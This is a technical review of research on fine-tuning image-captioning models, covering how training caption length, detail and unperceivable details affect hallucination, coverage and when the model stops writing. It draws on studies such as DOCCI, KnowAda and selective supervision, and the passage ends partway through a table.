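The results show that a small model fine-tuned on DOCCI can do at least as well as general models of its time. With the same training captions, increasing the model's size from 3 to 10 billion parameters cut the share of non-entailed sentences from 28.4% to 20.3%, at almost the same caption length. This agrees with the experiment that put examples in the prompt, where the same human captions harmed weak models far more than strong ones.

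*DOCCI* (2024), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports an earlier comparison between a fine-tuned PaLI model with 5 billion parameters and GPT-4V, a much stronger general model that was OpenAI's vision model at the time. People who judged the captions side by side found GPT-4V more accurate and PaLI more detailed. This is the same trade-off as in the bicycle example, although either the fine-tuning or the difference between the models could have caused it.

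### Short captions

When the training captions are short, the zero-shot caption is often longer than the fine-tuned one and can be the one that hallucinates. Bucciarelli and colleagues trained LLaVA on COCO's short captions. Their zero-shot prompt was "Briefly caption the image", but the base model often wrote captions longer than the references and added unsupported details. Given a poster that reads "In God I Trust", it described a different religious text and included a psalm number. Given a road sign that welcomes drivers to Burnaby, it gave the name correctly but added that snowflakes are a symbol of the season there.

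After training, the poster's caption gives only the text on the poster, and the sign's caption gives the text on the sign and mentions the graffiti. The wine bottle's caption, which had included a 2013 vintage, now gives only the name on the label. These examples come from prompt learning, which does not change the model's weights. They show that a model can learn to leave out its guesses with very little training, but they are not evidence about full fine-tuning.

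In other examples from the same paper, the fully fine-tuned model gave less specific captions than the prompt-learning version. For a magazine page about Burman gearboxes, it mentioned only a book page with a picture of a machine, while the prompt-learning version named the gearboxes. It also described as simply a watch what the prompt-learning version called a Rolex, and it described a man and a woman with fake moustaches as two people holding up pink and brown objects. These captions are less useful, especially to someone who can't see the picture, though most are not false.

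The CIDEr scores fit this account. Full fine-tuning on COCO raised LLaVA-1.5's score on that dataset from 53.9 to 111.4, mainly because the model learned COCO's phrasing. A much smaller captioner that the researchers trained from scratch on COCO scored 126.2. On TextCaps, a dataset whose captions require reading the text in the image, LLaVA-1.5's score fell from 43.5 to 39.3 after full fine-tuning and to 40.2 after LoRA. Prompt learning on the same COCO captions raised the TextCaps score to 51.5, so training on short captions does not necessarily cause a drop.

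Even the drop on TextCaps depends on the baseline. The newer LLaVA-1.6 started at only 20.9 because its zero-shot captions were long and looked nothing like the references. Full fine-tuning raised its score to 38.9, almost exactly the level to which LLaVA-1.5 had fallen, so the two fine-tuned models match the references about equally well.

CLIPScore, which uses the CLIP encoder to compare a caption with the image, gives a little more evidence that the captions lost detail. For LLaVA-1.5 on TextCaps, it fell from 0.802 to 0.728 after full fine-tuning. However, it tends to reward descriptive captions and does not count false statements. The study did not measure hallucination, so the evidence that short training captions reduce it comes from a few examples that the researchers selected.

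Fine-tuning on COCO probably reduces hallucinations per caption somewhat, simply because the captions become shorter. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) found invented objects in both short and long captions from general models, with more in the long ones. Determining whether precision also rises would require counting true and false statements in captions from before and after fine-tuning.

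### Specialist captions

In specialist fields, zero-shot captions often lack what the task needs, so fine-tuning can improve them more. The results still depend on the base model. Roberto and Kim fine-tuned four small models on MIRCaps, their dataset for surveillance and general images. Its image captions average 13 words and came from a larger model, InternVL3.5-14B.

BLEU-4 measures how many of an output's word sequences, up to four words long, also occur in the dataset's reference captions. Fine-tuning raised the score of the smallest model, SmolVLM with 256 million parameters, from 0.05 to 0.26. The two older captioning models, BLIP and BLIP-2, also improved. But Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which had by far the best score before fine-tuning, dropped from 0.29 to 0.13. Its scores on two other measures of overlap with the references also fell, from 0.36 to 0.09 on CIDEr-D and from 0.49 to 0.46 on METEOR.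 Its scores barely changed on two measures that compare meaning more than wording.

Roberto and Kim suggest that the untuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored higher because it wrote longer and more varied captions. That seems unlikely, because the references are about 13 words long and BLEU lowers the score for words that no reference contains. The prompt may explain more of the difference. In the printed example, the researchers asked Qwen for one sentence on the vehicle's type, size, colour and condition, which are nearly the same attributes they had asked InternVL3.5-14B to cover when it wrote the training captions. With that prompt, the base model was already producing captions close to the dataset's, so fine-tuning had little to improve.

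None of these scores measures whether the fine-tuned models made more false statements. The sample captions for a photograph of a yellow taxi are mixed. SmolVLM's fine-tuned caption is short and sensible, and drops the base model's rambling account of banners and street lights. The fine-tuned BLIP caption degenerates into repeated fragments about the car's path and direction. The fine-tuned BLIP-2 caption adds that the taxi is "likely a sedan, in good condition", which is the kind of detail the dataset trains models to include.

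Fine-tuning helped more for a model that started further from its task. In *Multi-Modal LLM based Image Captioning in ICT*, Chao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked with flowcharts and signal diagrams from telecommunications documents. Signal diagrams show the messages that pass between parts of a network. A useful caption has to give every step and branch in the right order.

General models made serious errors on such images. For one flowchart, the untuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B got a decision wrong and left out the fifth and sixth steps, while the 32-billion-parameter version made a mistake at the fourth step. LLaVA-1.5-7B copied the sample text from the prompt instead of describing the diagram. The researchers also report that such models reverse the direction of messages in signal diagrams.

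Chao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B with LoRA in three stages and measured the results on 100 diagrams and 300 multiple-choice questions:

| Training so far | BLEU against expert captions | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 62.0% |
| 7,233 synthetic diagrams with captions | 0.39 | 65.7% |
| Plus 2,274 real diagrams with expert captions | 0.58 | 66.7% |
| Plus 1,573 questions and answers | 0.13 | 72.3% |

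Nearly all of the improvement in BLEU came from the expert captions. Some of it is surely due to format, because the experts wrote to fixed templates and BLEU measures how closely the wording matches. The 300 questions are a partial check, since their answers don't depend on the template. After both captioning stages, the model answered 14 more of them correctly than the base model. That suggests a small improvement in reading the diagrams, though part of it may be chance.

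The last stage of fine-tuning produced the best answers but sharply lowered the captions' BLEU score. The researchers therefore recommend the second-stage model for captioning and the third-stage model for questions. Their main results, a BLEU of 0.58 and an accuracy of 72.3%, come from these two versions respectively, and no single version achieved both. The fine-tuned model also kept some of the general models' faults. It still often picks the wrong next step where lines merge in complex flowcharts, and it misidentifies where a message ends in signal diagrams if the arrow crosses several nodes.

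The details in an expert's flowchart caption are mostly printed text and arrows, which a model can read if the resolution is high enough, whereas a DOCCI caption may depend on a tiny object or a faint pattern in the background. This difference probably matters. The expert captions also give the model a consistent order for describing what it reads. However, neither study of specialist captions counted false statements, so their gains and losses cannot be compared with the changes in precision that Min and colleagues measured.

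### What zero-shot captions lack and get wrong

The zero-shot caption is often more accurate, but it leaves out a lot. On ImageInWords, Min and colleagues found zero-shot coverage of 54.9% to 72.5% for the eight models. Even with a prompt that asked for detail, the best model's captions left more than a quarter of the questions about the images without a correct answer. The captions tend to omit materials and textures, things in the background, and the relative positions of objects. In one example, GPT-4.1-mini described a building but omitted the shadows and a fountain spout shaped like a lion's head.

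General models also differ a great deal in how much they write. Steiner and colleagues print nine models' captions for a photograph of a saddled brown horse. The general model mPLUG-Owl2 mentions only a horse on the ground, a shed and some trees. VILA writes several sentences about the sheen of the horse's coat, the gentle swish of its tail and the excitement of the ride to come. Much of that is mood or speculation, which lengthens the caption without adding information about the picture.

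Zero-shot captions also contain false statements. Between 16% and 36% of the statements in them failed Min and colleagues' precision check, and the weaker models had the highest failure rates. Chen and colleagues found at least one invented object in 49.0% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions for 500 COCO images, which is consistent with Yue and colleagues' result.

Counting errors are common. GPT-4.1-mini described a building with five windows as having six, and Qwen3-VL-8B described each dish on a table as having nine round indentations. Qwen3-VL-8B also misidentified baked snails as something like custard, and described a goat as having a star-shaped patch it did not have and as facing away from the camera when it was not. CHAIR would miss most of these errors.

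In other errors, the models added things that would be normal in such a scene. LLaVA-1.5 put a clock on a wall that had none. For the photograph of the horse, InstructBLIP described three people standing around the animal and two parked cars, none of which appear in any of the other eight captions. The fine-tuned models' captions of the same photograph described the horse's features in short, confident sentences but contradicted each other. The fine-tuned PaLI had the horse facing right, and the fine-tuned PaliGemma had it facing left. The 3-billion-parameter version of PaliGemma 2 put a white star on the horse's chest, while the 10-billion-parameter version put it on the horse's side.

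The wording of the prompt also changes the zero-shot caption, and so affects any before-and-after comparison. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* reports that instructions written to discourage invented objects reduced them without any training. Fine-tuning will therefore look better than it is if the base model was given a careless prompt. If that prompt asks for a brief caption and the training captions are long, fine-tuning will get credit for detail that a better prompt might have produced.

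## Training on visible details the model cannot make out

Training on DOCCI's human captions lowered the precision of both models that Min and colleagues fine-tuned, although annotators wrote those captions to describe what the photographs show. One possible reason is that people can make out details that the model cannot. Chen and colleagues call this a supervision-perception mismatch, and use it to explain why LLaVA-1.5-7B got worse when they trained it on a stronger model's descriptions. Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *HallE-Control*, a paper first titled *HallE-Switch*, made an early version of the argument. It has five steps:

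1. A training caption states a detail, such as the number of cars in a photograph.
2. The vectors that the language model receives from the vision encoder do not determine that detail.
3. The training loss still depends on the probability the model gives to the annotator's exact word.
4. The model can therefore lower the loss only by learning which words are likely there, given the rest of the picture and the text so far.
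5. The fine-tuned model does the same with new images, and so states details it has not read from them.

If every step holds, a model can learn to write false captions from captions that are all true.

### How much of a caption is out of reach

Dense captions contain many details that small models get wrong. Yanuka and colleagues turned each DOCCI caption into about 13 questions and asked them of three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. LLaVA-1.5-7B and TinyLLaVA each failed an average of 6.3 questions per caption, and PaliGemma failed 5.5. About half of the failed questions were the same for all three models. These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because a question counted as failed if at least three of a model's ten answers were wrong.

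Zhai and colleagues found the same kind of detail in LLaVA's instruction data, where GPT-4 had to mention every object on COCO's lists. GPT-4 added no other objects, but some listed objects were so small, blurred or hidden that even people had trouble finding them.

However, a wrong answer does not prove that the encoder lost the detail. The image vectors may contain the detail even if the language model does not use it. Training on the caption could then teach the model to read the detail rather than guess it, and the argument would fail at its second step.

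There is good evidence that the encoder is at least part of the problem. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) points out that LLaVA reduced every image to 224 by 224 pixels and LLaVA-1.5 to 336 by 336. It adds that CLIP's training concentrates on the most prominent objects, at the expense of backgrounds, counts and relations between objects. Zhai and colleagues tested resolution directly with a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA. For the lowest setting, they shrank the images to 112 pixels and enlarged them again. They then scored detailed captions of 100 photographs:

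| Image resolution | Share of mentioned objects that were invented | Captions with an invented object | Coverage of objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 pixels | 21.7% | 79% | 32.0% |
| 224 pixels | 19.3% | 74% | 32.8% |
| 336 pixels | 16.0% | 64% | 33.4% |

The captions averaged 109 to 113 words at all three settings, so length cannot explain the improvement. A larger language model helped less consistently. Going from 7 to 33 billion parameters lowered the share of invented objects from 25.3% to 21.8%, but at both sizes 82% of captions contained an invented object.

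Later studies differ on how much the encoder contributes to hallucination. *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared encoders across ten types of hallucination and found that the choice of encoder made a significant difference. *Do Vision Encoders Truly Explain Object Hallucination?* (2025) re-examined an earlier claim that the encoder's limited capacity is the root cause, and concluded that this limit alone does not necessarily explain invented objects.

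The mismatch argument clearly does not explain some errors. After LLaVA-1.5 described a clock on a wall that had none, Chen and colleagues asked it whether there was a clock in the image, and it correctly answered no. The image vectors evidently held enough information to rule out the clock, but the model had not used it when writing the caption.

### Why the loss favours a guess

Suppose the encoder loses the detail the model needs to count the cars in a car park, but every training caption gives their number. The number is two in 50% of the captions, three in 30% and four in 20%. The model can assign some probability to each number and some to "several", which is true of every photograph if taken loosely enough to include two.

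If p is the share of captions with each number and q is the probability the model gives to it, the average loss at that word is:

L = − Σ p log q

The table shows the result for four ways of dividing the probability, using natural logarithms:

| Strategy | "two" | "three" | "four" | "several" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the captions' frequencies | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.03 |
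| Mostly "two" | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 1.55 |
| "Several" half the time | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.72 |
| Mostly "several" | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 3.33 |

Matching the frequencies gives the lowest possible loss. No training caption uses the word "several", so giving it any probability raises the loss. If the model gives "several" a probability of s and keeps the relative probabilities of the numbers the same, the loss rises by −log(1 − s), so training pushes s toward zero.

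The fine-tuned model then describes new photographs of car parks. If it always picks the most likely word, it writes "two" every time and is wrong for half of them. If it samples words according to their probabilities, it is wrong 62% of the time (1 − (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²)). Writing "several cars" would be less specific but never wrong.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a more general result about text. They show that a language model trained only on true statements will still produce false ones if it cannot tell the two apart. Their proof turns the model into a classifier, which labels a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. The classifier then sorts a half-and-half mixture of true statements and random false ones. If it mislabels a share m of them, the model's own error rate is at least:

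2m − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of plausible true and false statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For someone's birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and one right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it has a high loss because it matches the training text poorly. The paper contrasts a confident "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn", much as a captioner might choose between "two cars" and the less specific "several cars".

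More captions would not help a captioner count cars if the count is missing from the vectors it receives, whereas a language model could in principle learn every birthday from enough text.

Real images usually contain more information than the example assumes. A crowded scene makes "four" more likely even if the model cannot separate the cars, so its guesses will often be better than guesses based only on overall frequencies. The model can also lower its training loss by memorising the number that goes with a particular photograph, which does not help with new ones. Both complicate the fourth step, but neither would train the model to write "several".

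Different captions would change the outcome. If some annotators wrote "several" instead of a number, the model would learn that frequency too. "Several" would become the most likely word once it appeared in more than a third of the captions, because "two" would then appear in fewer than a third. The captions would therefore need to be vague in only some of the cases where the model cannot count.

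### Whether the guesses carry over

Early evidence that guesses carry over to new inputs comes from text-only models. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that a model deals with training questions beyond its knowledge by learning a single "blind guess", which ignores the question:

P_unf = argmin Σ L(P, sᵢ)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples, sᵢ is the target answer for example i, and P_unf is the distribution of answers P with the lowest total loss. For ordinary fine-tuning, P_unf is how often each answer occurs among those examples, as with the cars.

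Kang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the open 7-billion-parameter model Llama 2 on multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU. In one training set, the correct answers were spread evenly over the letters A to D. In another, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C, half of each. Both fine-tuned models tended to choose the right letter on new questions that were familiar. As the questions became less familiar, each model's answers approached the mix of correct letters for unfamiliar questions in its training set, which was an even spread over the four letters for the first model and half B and half C for the second.

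An experiment with TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers, showed that the same habit can be harmless. A model trained on the correct answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. A second model, trained to answer unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", increasingly gave that response instead. A third model was trained on "I don't know" just as often, but for randomly chosen questions, and it answered "I don't know" equally often whether or not a question was familiar.

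Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. A model earned 2 points for a right answer and lost 3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options averaged −1.75 points (0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3). The model guessed at unfamiliar questions when it also lost 3 points for declining to answer, but declined when there was no penalty for doing so.

Kang and colleagues also tested longer texts, which are more like captions. They fine-tuned Llama 2 to summarise the plots of films, books and shows. Its summaries of unfamiliar titles were about as detailed as those of familiar ones, but more of the details were false. For example, it described *Sam and Friends*, an early television puppet show, as the story of a small yellow dog and its owner.

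These experiments support the last two steps of the argument only by analogy. They concern missing facts rather than details lost from an image. A captioner can also use whatever else it makes out in the image, so it is not guessing blindly in the same sense.

Zhai and colleagues ran a more direct test on images. They used RAM, an image-recognition model, as a stand-in for what LLaVA's encoder can detect, and put brackets around every object in the training captions that RAM had missed. After fine-tuning on these captions, LLaVA put some objects in brackets when it described new photographs. The table gives the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image:

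| Model | Ordinary captions | Objects in brackets | Objects without brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, 7 billion parameters | 25.3% | 63.9% | 17.1% |
| LLaVA, 13 billion parameters | 16.0% | 62.3% | 11.6% |

The habit of naming hard-to-detect objects carried over to new images, where most of those objects were absent. The model could partly distinguish them from the others, since an object in brackets was about four or five times as likely to be invented as one without. But the 7-billion-parameter model bracketed fewer than two objects per caption, and more than half of the objects it invented were not in brackets.

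The paper reports that the brackets reduced hallucination by 44% for the smaller model, from 25.3% to 14.0%. Its other figures indicate that the 14.0% excludes invented objects in brackets. With those included, about 25% of the objects were still invented. The model had learned to label many of its guesses, which is useful to a reader, but not to make fewer of them.

A second experiment did reduce them. Zhai and colleagues froze LLaVA and trained one added layer, W, that changes the vector e from which the model predicts each word:

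e′ = e + εWe

The researchers set ε to −1 for training captions that mention only objects RAM had detected, and to +1 for captions that also mention undetected objects. For new images, the user can choose any value in between. Without brackets, the 7-billion-parameter model's share of invented objects was 26.6% at +1 and 20.9% at −1, compared with 25.3% for ordinary LLaVA. Coverage at −1 was 33.9%, close to ordinary LLaVA's 33.6%, and the captions were longer. Leaving out objects that are hard to detect therefore reduced hallucination somewhat without making the captions less complete. The test used only 100 photographs and models from 2023, and it counted only whole objects.

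### Rewriting captions to fit the model

KnowAda, short for Knowledge Adapted fine-tuning, applies the same idea to every kind of detail. Yanuka and colleagues designed it to remove from each training caption what the model being trained cannot make out. It has four stages:

1. Gemini 1.5 Flash reads the caption and writes questions that the caption answers, such as "How many limousines are parked underneath the track?"
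2. The model to be trained looks at the image and answers each question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
3. Gemini 1.5 Flash marks each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the caption. The question's difficulty is the number of wrong answers divided by the total.
4. A question is unknown if its difficulty exceeds a chosen threshold, T. Gemini 1.5 Pro then rewrites the caption to remove or blur whatever answers the unknown questions, for example by changing "three limousines" to "vehicles".

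The paper misapplies its threshold rule in its example. The model correctly named the monorail in 6 of 10 answers, a difficulty of 0.4, and gave the right number of limousines in 4 of 10, a difficulty of 0.6. With T at 50%, the monorail is known and the limousines are unknown. The paper states that both become unknown if T rises to 70%. Under its rule, both become known because 0.4 and 0.6 are below 0.7, so the caption keeps both details. The rest of the paper mostly follows the rule. It treats T = 100% as leaving the captions unchanged, and its lowest threshold produces the plainest captions.

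The main experiments set T at 20%, which is strict because it removes a detail even if the model gets it right 70% of the time. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the rewriting shortened DOCCI's human captions from an average of 122 words to 81.

Yanuka and colleagues then fine-tuned three models on the original and the rewritten captions. People checked the statements in the resulting captions against the images, using 20 images per model:

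| Model | Training captions | False statements | Coverage | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | Original | 33.4% | 48.1% | 109 |
| LLaVA-7B | Rewritten | 17.1% | 31.8% | 55 |
| TinyLLaVA | Original | 51.8% | 31.4% | 100 |
| TinyLLaVA | Rewritten | 34.5% | 22.5% | 53 |
| PaliGemma | Original | 20.4% | 43.2% | 62 |
| PaliGemma | Rewritten | 18.3% | 38.9% | 65 |

The paper reports 51.8% for both the true and the false statements by TinyLLaVA trained on the original captions, so that figure must be slightly off.

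For LLaVA-7B, the share of false statements and the length of the captions both fell by about half, and coverage fell by a third. A user who needs the detail may not consider this an improvement. The number of false statements fell proportionally more than the number of true ones, dropping by about two-thirds, from 33.2% to 11.2% of the number of statements in the reference captions.

The trade-off was better in one larger experiment, which trained PaliGemma on 95,000 captions from PixelProse, a dataset of model-written descriptions. By automatic scoring, the share of false statements fell from 44.1% to 35.0%, while coverage barely changed, from 38.4% to 38.2%. The captions still shortened from 70 words to 48.

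### Removing details at random

These results do not show that the unknown details were the problem. KnowAda also makes the training captions shorter and less specific, and that alone could reduce false statements. To separate the two effects, Yanuka and colleagues removed details at random instead of choosing the unknown ones. They trained LLaVA-7B on the result and scored its captions with Decomposed NLI:

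| Details removed from the training captions | False statements | Coverage | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 33.7% | 109 |
| Random details | 34.7% | 23.9% | 55 |
| Unknown details | 33.7% | 25.8% | 55 |

Randomly removing details lowered the share of false statements by 12.5 points, and KnowAda lowered it by 13.5. More than 90% of the improvement therefore came from training on less detailed captions, regardless of which details were missing. Targeting the unknown details added one point of accuracy and about two points of coverage.

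Yanuka and colleagues conclude from this comparison that unknown information does contribute to hallucination, since KnowAda did better than random removal on every measure. Its lead is very small given that each model appears to have been trained only once. The lead is also in doubt on one measure, the share of statements that the reference supports. KnowAda scores 58.9% in this comparison and random removal 57.9%, but the paper's main results list 56.9% for what should be the same KnowAda model, which would put random removal ahead.

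Random removal worked almost as well as KnowAda, which weakens the mismatch argument's claim that unknown details are the main cause of the model's false statements. Nearly half of the details in the original captions were unknown to LLaVA-7B, and random removal should leave that proportion about the same because it removes known and unknown details alike. If that proportion determined how often the model makes false statements, random removal would have changed little.

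The comparison would be more convincing with a higher threshold. At 20%, many of the details KnowAda removed as "unknown" were ones the model usually got right, so KnowAda's choices were closer to random than that label suggests. Removing only the details the model nearly always gets wrong might show a larger difference.

Random removal could also work by discouraging guesses. Suppose, in the car example, that 48% of the captions lose their number at random. When the model cannot count the cars, it is most likely to leave out the number (48%, against 26% for "two"). When it can count them, it is still slightly more likely to give the correct number (52%). A model that always writes the most likely wording would then drop its guesses and keep the numbers it can read, without anyone having to find out which those are. The mismatch argument can therefore explain the result, but it no longer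 supports its main practical recommendation, which is to find out what each model cannot see.

A simpler explanation is that shorter captions contain fewer mistakes because they describe only the most obvious things in the picture. PaliGemma's results on DOCCI fit this. Its captions did not get shorter after training on the rewritten data, and its share of false statements barely fell. Length also matters in models not fine-tuned on dense captions. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* reports that InstructBLIP hallucinated around ten times as much in long captions as in short ones.

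Methods that reward accuracy directly can have the same effect. In *Beyond Saying Less*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning on its own descriptions and found that standard methods often reduced hallucination by making the model mention fewer objects. They then changed the rewards so that each part of a sentence was rewarded for correct new objects and penalised for invented ones. The hallucination rate fell from 11.8% to 9.4%, while coverage of objects rose from 50.5% to 69.6%. This was possible because the original model had been leaving out many objects it could recognise.

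The best evidence for the mismatch argument comes from Min and colleagues, who found that captions written by their prompting method, unlike human captions, did not lower precision. Less detailed captions cannot explain that result, because the fine-tuned models also described more of each image than before. The method normally uses the captioning model's own descriptions, so its captions should mostly contain details the model can make out.

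Even these captions sometimes included false details. Min and colleagues' method gives the model written reminders of what it tends to leave out, and one reminder for Qwen3-VL-8B was to confirm the exact placement of objects. With this reminder, the model correctly added that a fork and knife lay beside a dish in one photograph, but in another it falsely added that a chicken stood slightly higher than a goat's head. The reminder led the model to invent a detail when it could not make out the arrangement.

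The comparison between the two sets of captions still doesn't isolate the effect of the mismatch. Human captions can also differ from a model's own in length, phrasing and use of information from outside the image, and any of these differences could have contributed to the drop in precision.

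## Learning the length and style of the training captions

During fine-tuning, a model very quickly learns the length and phrasing of its training captions, including how many claims each sentence contains and what kinds of detail to mention. It then writes descriptions that follow the same pattern for every photograph, even when it cannot identify enough detail to fill them.

### Why style is cheaper to learn than perception

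Every caption in a dense dataset has roughly the same style. If a dataset contains 10,000 captions, the model gets 10,000 examples of caption length and sentence structure, but perhaps only 40 that mention a brass house-number plate, and each plate looks different. The base model can also already write long descriptive text, so fine-tuning only has to make such text more likely. Reading a small plate may require finer detail from the vision encoder, which fine-tuning often leaves frozen. A model may not even need training to adopt the style, since three example captions in a prompt lowered the precision of all eight models that Min and colleagues tested.

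Xu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-Flan*, give an early measure of how few examples a change of style takes. They trained a LLaVA model with 13 billion parameters on about 1.66 million examples from 187 tasks, such as reading text and classifying objects. Most of the reference answers were short, so the model learned to answer briefly. The researchers then trained it on just 1,000 longer answers written by GPT-4:

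| Benchmark | Before the 1,000 examples | After |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bench (free-form answers) | 38.5 | 78.3 |
| MME (perception and reasoning) | 1537.8 | 1490.6 |
| MM-Bench (multiple choice) | 69.8 | 67.6 |
| POPE (which objects are present) | 85.9 | 86.1 |
| Average of four image-classification sets | 87.2 | 84.0 |

The paper's tables give the LLaVA-Bench score as 78.3, though one sentence in the text gives it as 78.5. LLaVA-Bench favours the detailed answers that people tend to prefer, so the score doubled because the format changed, not because the model got better at recognising what was in the images. With more GPT-4 examples, the score fell again, and the model increasingly answered "yes" to questions about absent objects.

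The 1,000 examples had such a large effect partly because they came last in training, as narrow captioning data also does. When Xu and colleagues mixed them in with the other 1.66 million examples, the model scored only 52.7 on LLaVA-Bench.

Better scores on the recognition benchmarks required much more varied data, and a captioning dataset has only one task. With about 100,000 training examples in total, a model trained on 10 tasks scored 723.9 on MME, and one trained on all 187 tasks scored 1314.3. Some of that difference probably also comes from the question format, because MME consists of yes-or-no questions.

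Fine-tuning on short captions can make a model leave out details that it is able to describe. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva (2025), in *The Devil is in the EOS*, started with three models fine-tuned on COCO, which wrote captions of 10 to 12 words for DOCCI's photographs. They trained the models further on COCO images without the reference captions, only to lower the probability of the stop token, the marker that ends a caption. They updated only the component connecting the vision encoder to the language model.

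The captions grew to 22–37 words. Their scores on CAPTURE, which compares objects, attributes and relations with those in a reference caption, rose from 31–32 to 42–47. This training did not show the models what to describe, so they could evidently recognize more than their short captions had mentioned. The paper also reports that the longer captions had a higher rate of hallucination.

Newer models learn the caption length of their training data just as readily. *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (Hu, Yang et al., 2026) compared Qwen3-VL-4B with a version fine-tuned on PixMo captions. Fine-tuning shortened the average caption for ImageInWords photographs from 257 tokens to 131 and cut the number of facts in it from about 14 to 8. Accuracy changed much less. In the last quarter of the captions, 29.8% of sentences contradicted a human reference before fine-tuning and 26.7% did after.

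*What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar result for geometry diagrams. Every kind of training it tested improved the reading of diagrams, except supervised fine-tuning on images and text together. But diagrams are very different from photographs, and none of these studies compares how quickly a model learns style with how quickly it learns perception within a single captioning run.

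### When a model stops writing

A model could pick the stop token at any point, but a trained model gives it a substantial probability only at the end of a sentence. There it competes with the first word of another sentence. Yue and colleagues investigated what this choice depends on, using LLaVA-1.5-7B and 500 detailed descriptions from LLaVA's instruction data. They measured the probability of stopping after each sentence, then changed the image or hid part of the text:

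| Change | Effect on the probability of stopping |
|---|---|
| Cover the image with noise | Higher |
| Add a random second image | Lower |
| Hide the first 30 tokens of the description | Lower |

The position in the text was the same in every condition, so a learned tendency to stop after a certain number of words cannot explain the differences. The researchers conclude that the model compares the text so far with what it can detect in the image. Noise leaves less to describe, so the existing text covers more of what remains. A second image adds things the text has not covered, and hiding the first 30 tokens removes part of the description.

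They also traced which earlier tokens most affected each prediction. For an ordinary word near the end of a description, the current sentence mattered about as much as all the previous sentences together. For the stop token, the previous sentences mattered much more.

If this interpretation is right, the probability of stopping is a rough signal that the model has described everything it can make out. The tests do not show how accurate the signal is. LLaVA-1.5 was also trained on these descriptions, so it may have partly memorised where they end, but memorisation would not explain why the changes to the image had opposite effects.

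### How long training captions suppress stopping

A training caption with eight sentences has seven sentence ends where the reference continues and one where it stops. Suppose that after the third sentence the model has covered everything it can make out. It gives the stop token a probability of 0.5, the reference's next word 0.2 and all other words 0.3 between them. Ordinary training computes the probability of the reference word as:

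p(y) = exp(z_y) / Σ exp(z_j), summed over every token j in the vocabulary

Here z_j is the model's score for token j, and y is the next word in the reference caption. The loss is −log 0.2, or about 1.61. Its derivative with respect to the stop token's score equals that token's probability, 0.5, so training lowers the score, and the push is stronger when the probability is higher. Training also raises the probability of y, which begins a description of something the model may be unable to detect in the image.

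Yue and colleagues' alternative, selective supervision, leaves the stop token out of the sum wherever the reference continues:

p*(y) = exp(z_y) / Σ exp(z_j), summed over every token j except the stop token

The formula leaves out the stop token's score, so the reference word's probability becomes 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4, and the loss is about 0.92. Training at this position therefore does not lower the stop token's score, but the model still learns which word comes next if the caption continues. At the end of the caption, where the reference stops, training uses the ordinary formula and makes stopping more likely.

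The researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B this way for one pass over its 150,000 instruction examples, using LoRA, and tested it on 500 COCO images:

| | Original model | After selective supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Captions with an invented object | 50.0% | 36.8% |
| Share of mentioned objects that were invented | 15.4% | 11.3% |
| Coverage of objects | 77.1% | 74.3% |
| Words per caption | 100.6 | 76.2 |

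Ordinary training on the same data left hallucination at about its original level. Of the objects that the original model named and the new model omitted, 263 (72%) were invented and 104 were real. By comparison, about 27% of all the different objects in the original model's captions were invented.

The model's ability to recognise objects did not improve. Its POPE score was 86.0, compared with 85.9 for the original. The gain also looks smaller on FaithScore, which checks every fact in a caption against the image, not only the objects. The share of facts that failed the check fell from 13.0% to 11.6%, a drop of about a tenth, whereas the share of invented objects fell by about a quarter.

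Yue and colleagues also tested their explanation by filtering the training data. They scored each example by how strongly it would push the stop token down, minus how strongly it would push it up. Then they trained the original LLaVA-7B on different selections:

| Training data | Words per training example | Words per caption written | Captions with an invented object | Coverage of objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
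| All examples | 178 | 58 | 35.4% | 64.8% |
| Without the 20% that most suppress stopping | 168 | 46 | 27.0% | 58.9% |
| Without the 20% that least suppress stopping | 177 | 101 | 46.6% | 68.6% |
| Without a random 20% | 178 | 69 | 35.5% | 61.9% |

Removing the examples that least discourage the model from stopping nearly doubled the length of its captions, even though the average training example was almost as long as before. So caption length depends on both the average length of the training text and how often that text continues where the model would have stopped. These results come from single runs and are somewhat noisy, and removing 30% of the data reduced hallucination less than removing 20%.

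Training on long captions can make a model less likely to end its own captions, which may also help explain why removing random details from DOCCI's captions worked almost as well as KnowAda. Both methods shortened the captions, leaving fewer places where the text continued after the model had run out of things to describe.

### Whether more detail must mean more error

"More detail" can mean more claims or harder ones, and the two have different effects. Suppose a model is right about 90% of easy claims, such as the main objects and their colours, and 60% of hard ones, such as small objects and exact positions:

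| Caption | Expected false claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 6 easy claims | 0.6 | 90% |
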